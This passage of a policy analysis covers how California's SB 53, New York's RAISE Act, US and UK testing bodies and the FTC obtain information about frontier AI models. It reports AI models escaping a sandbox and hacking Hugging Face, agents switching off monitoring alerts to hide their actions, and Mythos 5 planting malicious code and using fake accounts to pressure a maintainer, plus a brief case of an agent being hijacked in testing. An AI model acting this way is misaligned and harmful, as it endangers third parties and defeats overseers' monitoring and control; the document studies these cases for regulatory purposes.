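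These definitions leave out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell Cal OES. The EU's Code would give a signatory five days to report the same theft. The definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter does include a theft of weights that causes loss of property, but it is used only to identify which employees the chapter protects.

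The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 tested the definitions within seven months. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company did not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face because nobody died or was injured and the harm was not catastrophic. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law's text excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

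The fourth definition could therefore still apply. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. OpenAI could answer that the models broke through a barrier without deceiving anyone, and that an attack on one company does not show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state would have a good reply on the risk of damage, since the models had shown that they could attack a third party with no human direction. It would have more difficulty showing that the models deceived anyone.

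A later disclosure fits the fourth definition better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If the agents did this outside any test to hide their actions, the incident would meet the definition if it also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is not public whether OpenAI sent Cal OES a report, because the law exempts these reports from the state's public-records act.

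### What an incident report contains

The report is brief. Cal OES's form must include fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. A company could file four sentences on the fifteenth day and add nothing later, and Cal OES could not require it to explain the cause. Signatories to the EU's Code, by contrast, commit to regular updates and a final report.

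The 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can report later than one that monitors them well. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

Any member of the public can also report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, so a victim such as Hugging Face, or researchers who trace an attack to a developer's agents, can describe what happened even if the developer does not. Cal OES may review these reports but does not have to, and it cannot require the developer to give its own account.

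From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Only a few companies are large frontier developers, so officials will struggle to write anything specific without identifying the company. The number of incidents may be the most useful figure in the first report. Even a count of zero would be informative, because developers disclosed many escapes in 2026.

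### Penalties and whistleblowers

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to publish or send a compliant document, fails to report an incident, makes a forbidden statement or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, but SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the Attorney General might still take action against them under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices in general.

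The people who worked on an assessment are the most likely to know if its summary is misleading. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employer may not prevent them from disclosing certain information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the authority to deal with the problem, and may not retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

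Cal OES, which receives the summaries, is not on that list. An employee who knows that a summary omitted a bad result would therefore do better to report it to the Attorney General, who can receive the report through the state's hotline and act on it. An engineer or contractor without safety responsibilities is not a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

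The protection is fairly strong in court. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee can also ask for an immediate order against retaliation, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. They must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and share concerns and responses each quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the concern accuses. The law does not require the company to send any of this to the state, but the process leaves a dated record of what the company's leaders knew, which an investigator with a subpoena could ask for.

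### Complaints and enforcement in 2026

Developers file through a secure online portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can also use the portal, and submissions are confidential. Cal OES does not have to publish how many summaries it receives, so outsiders cannot tell which companies have filed on time.

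Outsiders can check whether companies follow their published frameworks, and the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has done so twice with OpenAI. In February, it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had tried to clarify the passage in the safety report it published with the model.

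The second complaint concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May for SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, but the policy has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project.

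OpenAI might have assigned the tiers without publishing them. It might then have followed its framework, but it would still have to explain why its transparency reports lacked the summary of results that SB 53 requires. The Attorney General could settle this by asking OpenAI about the three models, but Cal OES has no right to an answer. The missing manipulation tier is the weakest part of the complaint, because manipulation is not among the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. The EU's Code does include manipulation, and the contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses both the EU term "systemic risk" and the Californian term "critical safety incident". The company therefore seems to have written one document for both regimes.

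The penalty for losing would be small. The maximum would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier for each model.

Complaints like these can also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force, so this could not have violated it. A company that made the same promise today would be taking a legal risk, and its lawyers would probably advise it to leave out the number.

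### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident on 16 November, but under older laws. He had opened an investigation in September, while his office continued "to more broadly monitor the AI industry's compliance with California laws", in the words of the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The first page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance law, but not SB 53.

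The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If none of the incidents injured anyone or met the fourth definition, OpenAI could have complied with SB 53's reporting rules without sending Cal OES any reports. The state learned the number only through its investigation. Even then, Bonta said, the company withheld detailed information about dozens of the incidents, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

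OpenAI says that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it will keep working with the Attorney General's office. The allegations have not yet gone to trial.

The older laws let the state ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models and to take any profits from the alleged violations, while SB 53 provides only for penalties. But the Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

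The complaint also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies. If those policies were part of the framework it published in May, the state might also have grounds for an SB 53 claim.

### Proposals to widen the law

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53, which it supported only after the Governor signed it. On 21 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face incident. It might not cover an agent that attacked only its developer's own systems (OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's), or one that damaged a third party's systems without touching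 confidential data.

An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. This may be true, but the proposal would add little to the costs of any company that already monitors its tests. OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web doubted that the changes could pass in time.

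### New York from January 2027

Governor Gavin Newsom of California described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and New York followed much of it in its RAISE Act. The final act uses the same thresholds, so most developers that file in California will also have to file in New York from 1 January 2027.

New York's officials will usually hear of an incident first. Suppose a developer discovers at nine in the morning on Friday 8 January 2027 that one of its agents has injured someone. If both deadlines run from that moment, the developer must report to New York's office by nine on Monday morning, while Cal OES may not receive a report until 23 January. The developer will know less after a single weekend, so New York's officials should expect gaps in the first report and follow it up. California's report, written up to 12 days later, could well be more complete.

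New York's office could choose to pass its reports to Cal OES, but California has less freedom to share in return. California lets officials send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", but it is unclear whether that includes agencies of other states, and this permission does not cover the confidential summaries.

The office's main advantage over Cal OES is its power to make rules that add to what developers must file. California's agency can do little more than let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's. New York could, for example, require a developer to list every model in internal use, attach the full assessment to a summary, or send an analysis of causes within a month of an incident. Such rules could solve many of the problems with California's summaries without a new statute. Companies could challenge a rule in court if they thought it went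 beyond the Act.

Still, the RAISE Act does not give officials a right to ask developers questions, and a rule is a poor substitute for one. A rule applies to every developer in the same way, and an agency normally has to propose it and consider public comments before adopting it. If officials read a report and want the test logs from a few days earlier, a rule that takes six months will not get them in time.

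The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, whose examiners inspect the banks it supervises, but the Act does not extend those inspection powers to AI developers. The department may still be better suited to receive the filings than an emergency agency, because its staff are used to reading confidential reports from companies reluctant to disclose much and know which omissions to look for. It will also need people who understand how developers test AI models.

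New York's higher penalties for repeat violations deter companies from breaking the law again more strongly than California's do. But they are still small compared with the revenue of any developer subject to the heaviest duties.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress could override California's and New York's rules on frontier AI. As of early December 2026, it has not passed a law doing so, though there have been several attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

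In November 2025, California Attorney General Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general who opposed a proposal to override state laws on AI risks through the annual defence bill (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the provision out of the bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not override those laws by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

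The Next Web reported that by August 2026 Congress was deadlocked and the Trump administration was still trying to stop states from acting alone. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. OpenAI has backed the laws in New York and Illinois, and wants states to pass compatible laws that can later become a national standard. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expected a national law in early 2027, after the new Congress arrives.

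SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A company that tests models for the US government under a confidentiality clause could therefore argue that it is not allowed to describe those tests to Cal OES.

Cal OES may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. Because that standard need not require reports to California, Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports from that developer even with SB 53 still in force. It would still receive the confidential summaries, which a different section requires.

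A federal override would have a larger effect. If Congress replaced the state laws without requiring filings of its own, officials would lose the summaries and incident reports and might have to rely again on what companies publish. The lawsuit against OpenAI would probably be safer, because it was brought under unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which apply to all businesses, not just AI companies. Much would depend on how Congress worded the override.

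## Testing by agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom

California's officials read what a company writes about its own models, while CAISI in the United States and AISI in the United Kingdom can test the models themselves. Both often test models before release, and sometimes test versions without the usual safeguards, but no law requires developers to give them access. When the White House asked two American companies in September 2026 to keep new models from the British testers, AISI had no legal power to require access.

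### The American agreements

CAISI's first agreements, separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 29 August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they set out how the institute would receive each company's "major new models" before and after release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

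The Trump administration kept the arrangement but changed its terms. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs".

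The announcements describe the agreements but do not include their text, so outsiders cannot see what changed. In 2024 the institute wrote about safety risks, ways to reduce them and its British partner. In 2026 it wrote about national security and the state of international competition in AI, and did not mention the UK. That suggests a change of purpose, though a press release is weak evidence of what an agreement requires.

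Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the new agreements came amid alarm in Washington about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. They let the centre evaluate models before and after release and do other research with the companies. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and testing can happen in classified settings.

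In a classified setting, CAISSI can ask a model secret questions about nuclear weapons and compare its replies with secret answers. The EU's experts may be unable to do this.

In 2025, researchers from the centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to CyberScoop, they combined security flaws in the product with a known technique that corrupts the information an agent relies on, and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. Testers who only asked the model questions would not have found this attack, because the weakness lay partly in the software around the model.

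### What a developer can hold back

The developer decides how much the testers see. NIST's 2024 announcement does not define "major new model", so a company could reasonably leave out an internal research model, such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach. Some developers share unreleased models with CAISSI, but an official cannot tell from a list of 40 evaluations which models are missing.

A company also chooses which version to send and when. It might send a version that still refuses dangerous requests, or send the right version only four days before release, leaving little time to fix any serious problem the testers find. The announcements promise access to models but do not mention companies' internal test results, training records or incident reports. CAISSI can ask for those, and a company that wants a useful evaluation may well provide them.

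It is unclear what a company would risk by breaking its agreement. A memorandum of understanding usually records the parties' intentions without creating enforceable duties, though the unpublished texts might contain some binding terms, for example on confidentiality. CAISI has no power to fine anyone.

California's law makes the voluntary tests slightly more visible. A large developer must say in its transparency report how much outside evaluators, probably including government ones, were involved. A company that skipped CAISI's tests could not suggest that it had taken part, since the law forbids materially false statements.

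### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to show the government their strongest models before release (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order gives the leading role to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only one of the bodies they must consult.

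The agencies first develop a classified benchmark that measures how well models can hack and defend computer systems. The NSA's director then decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

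The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to its first partners on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed 90 days, or 1 December 2026 in this example. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, or 15 February. Thirty days is enough for a large hacking test if the developer provides enough capacity.

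The order does not create an information power. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in form but points to the lasting arrangements it sets up, including the NSA's benchmark and a government-managed review window. It also describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment, but CAISI had announced three new testing agreements a month earlier.

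The order covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that gave expert help with a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

Because the threshold is classified, nobody outside the government can check whether a model exceeds it. The compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York are crude, but a journalist with a rough estimate of a training run's compute can ask why a company did not file. Under the order, a company that releases a model without a preview may have ignored the request, or the NSA may have told it that the model did not qualify.

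In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. Liu suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres take no money from the developers and already have secure facilities. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order gives none. Both changes would make the decisions more reliable, but other regulators would learn little more about a given model because the benchmark would stay secret.

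### The unpublished testing framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House invited OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to discuss it the next day. The testing metrics and reporting requirements remained undisclosed, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). In September CBS News reported that the administration still had not published the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

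One term that became public is that the review applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, according to an Axios report that TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) relays. The order itself does not distinguish between closed and open models. The limit is odd from a safety point of view, because a test before release is worth more for open models. Once anyone can download the weights, users can train the refusals away and the developer cannot take the model back, whereas a developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release or withdraw it.

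Secrecy also prevents regulators from dividing the work. No public rule in the framework would let an official in Sacramento determine whether a model released in October went through federal cyber testing. The company may have given the government 30 days, three days or nothing. If the official asks, the company may cite confidentiality and refuse to answer.

### Pressure behind the requests

The US government can put pressure on developers in ways that CAISI cannot. In June, for example, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* describes an export control order that led Anthropic to withdraw the models. Bloomberg reported that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing them to any foreign national. These accounts are consistent if the export control order barred only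 foreign nationals and Anthropic, unable to sort its users by nationality, switched the models off for everyone.

Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, said the approval requirement later extended to organisations that get early access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House says participation is voluntary, but the sources disagree.

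Export controls are a poor substitute for an information power. They can stop a company from supplying a model abroad, and a developer that has just seen a competitor lose its foreign customers that way will think carefully before refusing a request for early access. But they do not by themselves give a testing institute the right to see a failed evaluation or question the engineer who ran it.

The pressure could also make the tests less informative. If a high score on a hacking test can delay a launch or reduce the number of customers, the developer has a reason to give testers a weaker version of the model, or not to mention a technique that improves its performance. Testers without a right to see the company's own results would struggle to notice. No public evidence shows that a company has done this, but a regulator designing a testing scheme would want some way to check.

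### CAISSI's leadership and independence

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and pushed him out four days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, found that the centre still had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was its acting director.

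The centre has also stopped publishing its research, which included reports on how safely certain models performed. By August, members of Congress were asking why. The tests may continue, but fewer people now see the results. A state regulator cannot use them to check a developer's filing, and a hospital cannot read them when deciding whether to buy a product.

The centre's staff may also have new supervisors. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About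 six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

Supporters of the change say being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It might also get worrying test results to someone who can act on them sooner. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry.

The critics' worry is stronger because the two offices have already asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The same officials might therefore decide who may use a model and supervise the people who measure how dangerous it is. An accurate result could then embarrass those officials, for example by showing that they had approved a risky release. Outsiders could compare the result with the decision if it were published, but CAISSI has stopped publishing.

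### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Leading companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they kept their promises, according to the Associated Press.

The White House set the first deadlines on 3 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors will presumably apply.

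The group of six differs from the list of companies whose agreements CAISSI has announced. Microsoft has a testing agreement but is not among the six. Meta and Nvidia have promised to hire auditors, but neither appears in the May announcement.

It is unclear who will see the auditors' findings. If the reports go only to the company's management, they may improve its safety work, but the government will learn nothing directly. If they go to the White House, officials will learn more, although the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor and may influence what the auditor examines. A published summary would help other regulators most, and would also make companies and auditors more careful about what they put in writing.

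Other regulators could have a better legal claim to the reports than the administration that asked for them. The European Commission could plausibly use an Article 91 request to obtain a report on how a company contains models that it sells in the EU. To protect the findings, a company might have its lawyers commission the audit and then claim legal privilege.

Because the accord's commitments are voluntary, breaking them carries no obvious penalty. A company that hired no auditor would still risk bad publicity and the administration's displeasure, which could matter a good deal if it needs export permission or government contracts. A false public claim about an audit could also draw scrutiny from the FTC, which can issue subpoenas without relying on an AI statute. In California, a large developer that put the audits into its published safety framework and then skipped them could face a penalty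 under SB 53.

On 9 October the task force also said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The article mentions no statute or fine that backs this requirement.

### AISI's access and three tests

AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. They nevertheless judge it highly effective, and credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Microsoft has an agreement with AISI similar to the one it has in the United States, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let the institute test their models for years.

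Its work with OpenAI in 2025 shows how much a willing company can share. From May to August, AISI's researchers tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological and other weapons. OpenAI gave them non-public prototypes of its safeguards, test models without guardrails, its internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses to monitor for misuse.

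That combination let the testers work out where a defence failed. If a disguised request gets a harmful answer, the model or the monitor may have missed the danger, or the company's policy may have allowed the answer. Someone using the public product sees only the answer, but a researcher with the internal tools can test each part separately and tell the company which one to fix. AISI asked for and got much of the access that the Commission could order under Article 92.

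In the second case, in July 2026, models that AISI was testing for hacking ability acted against real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project, which could have reached everyone who relied on the software. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI (2026), nobody was harmed. The institute published an incident report, then strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its tests.

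AISI followed this with a third study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the evaluation in simulation and ran the model through it again. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less prominently.

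The targets in these repeat runs were simulated, as the model concluded, though its reasoning was sometimes wrong. The runs are therefore weaker evidence of how it would treat real people. But in July Mythos 5 had attacked real people on much the same reasoning, and the study recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's output describes the situation as a test.

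The July incident shows how voluntary testing can encourage candour. AISI disclosed a failure in its own laboratory, criticised a model whose developer can cut off AISI's access, and continued to study that model. Anthropic also analysed the behaviour itself. A company that expected a fine would have had more reason to let its lawyers control what it said. The incident also gives developers a fair reason to hesitate to agree to testing, because a government tester with weak isolation can expose the public to a dangerous model.

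### The US-first request

In early September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), the company declined to submit it. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others.

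On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. A senior administration official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

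That explanation is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier tests of Anthropic's models, unless American officials had always gone first but finished in time. The longer the American review takes, the less time AISI has before release. If a developer finished a model on 1 March, a 30-day American review would leave AISI ten days before a planned release on 10 April, and none before one on 31 March. By comparison, the 2025 work on OpenAI's safeguards ran from May to August.

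A few weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment to Reuters. The reversal allows developers to share their models but, as before, does not require them to. It also leaves unclear whether AISI got access to Mythos 5.1.

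Observers first treated the missing evaluation of Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's choice, but two weeks later it looked more like compliance with Washington. An institute that relies on consent may not know whether a company is withholding access by choice or to comply with its government, or whom to persuade. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access, but he could not force either Anthropic or the US government to explain why.

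### British plans for legislation

The UK government has not proposed a law that would give AISI a right of access. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" but did not promise a bill. In October the government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation, according to Butcher (2026).

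On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles that he wants other countries to accept when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). They include prompt reporting of incidents by developers and checks by independent experts. In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. The previous Saturday, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed them on their own research findings.

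A British prime minister can usually get a chief executive on the telephone, though leaders of smaller countries may find this harder. But a call does not give officials test results to check, and the chief executive does not have to answer. An agreement among G20 governments would not give the UK's AISI a right to enter a laboratory or demand a model unless Parliament also passed a law.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already under way, would require providers of essential services, data centres and managed IT services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, so officials would learn of incidents from the victims. If a developer's agent broke into a British data centre during a test, the data centre would have to report the attack, even if nobody there knew that an AI was responsible. The announcement does not describe a matching duty for the developer.

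### What consent buys and how it fails

The voluntary arrangements differ mainly in who does the checking and how much of it becomes public.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What the developer offers | What is public | Fine for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI agreements | CAISSI, with other federal evaluators | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | Announcements; the centre had stopped publishing reports by August 2026 | None announced |
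| Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | Closed models with strong cyber abilities, for up to 30 days before partners get them | The order, but in September not the framework | None in the order |
| White House Accord | Auditors hired by the company | Not yet clear | The deadlines | None announced |
| AISI agreements | AISI | Models, sometimes without safeguards, and internal safety tools | Selected research and incident reports | None |

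Governments have so far gained more technical knowledge through voluntary testing than through legal compulsion. CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations by May 2026, three months before the EU's enforcement powers began, and by early December the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92. Governments that test by agreement do not need to consult a board, justify a demand or wait for a court, and they can examine a model in development without first arguing about whether the law covers it.

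Some of the depth of this testing probably depends on the absence of penalties. Engineers who want help finding flaws will show a tester their half-finished safeguards, but they might share less with an agency that could use the same material to fine their employer. Companies also benefit because a government with extensive knowledge of weapons can test for dangers that a private firm cannot legally or safely explore.

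Access by agreement can end for reasons unrelated to risk. In 2026 AISI lost early access to a model while the US government controlled who could have it, and CAISI's findings stopped reaching the public although developers had not withdrawn from its agreements. A company worried about its own model could also decline a test, and the institute would know only that it had not received the model. Neither CAISI nor AISI can order a company to fix the problems it finds. NIST describes the improvements that follow from its agreements as voluntary.

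Depending on developers for access may also affect what testers publish. An institute that needs to test a developer's next model has a reason to word its findings on the current one gently, or to let the developer announce them first. AISI's reports on Mythos 5 are evidence against this, since they describe serious misbehaviour plainly. But AISI published them after the incident had involved real people, when not publishing would have been hard to defend.

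A law could give AISI a right of access for cases where a developer won't cooperate, and leave routine work to agreement. The main argument for such a law is that a developer selling a model in the UK could no longer refuse to have it tested. The argument against it is that companies may then share only what the law requires, and send lawyers to meetings that engineers now attend.

Such a law would have done little for AISI in September, however. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British rule about products on the British market would probably not have applied. Even under a broader rule, Anthropic would have had to choose between a British demand and a request from the US government, which had shown in June that it could cut off the company's foreign customers. British access to an American model not sold in Britain still depends mostly on the US government.

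## Subpoenas and securities filings

CAISI cannot make a developer answer questions, but the FTC can. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic under a power that applies to almost any American business. State attorneys general have similar powers. Securities law also requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their risks to investors, and Anthropic did so at great length before its shares began trading on 19 November.

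### How the FTC compels information

The FTC's main tool in a consumer-protection case is the civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that it can issue before it sues. Under the U.S. Code, a demand can require documents, physical objects, written answers, testimony or any combination of these. The FTC must state what conduct it is investigating and which law that conduct may violate, and a commissioner must sign the demand.

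The FTC can demand information from anyone it has reason to believe may hold relevant information, even if they are not suspects. It could send a demand to the cloud company that hosts a model, an outside evaluator or a former employee. The European Commission cannot question any of them under Article 91 of the AI Act. The FTC can also choose who testifies. An engineer who saw a test fail would have to describe it under oath, and could refuse to answer only by claiming a legal right or privilege. The government can override the privilege against self-incrimination by granting immunity.

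Companies also answer written questions under oath. When a company hands over documents, someone who knows the facts must swear that the company has produced everything the demand covers. If the FTC demanded reviewers' comments on a risk assessment and the developer withheld a dissenting comment, its sworn certificate would be false.

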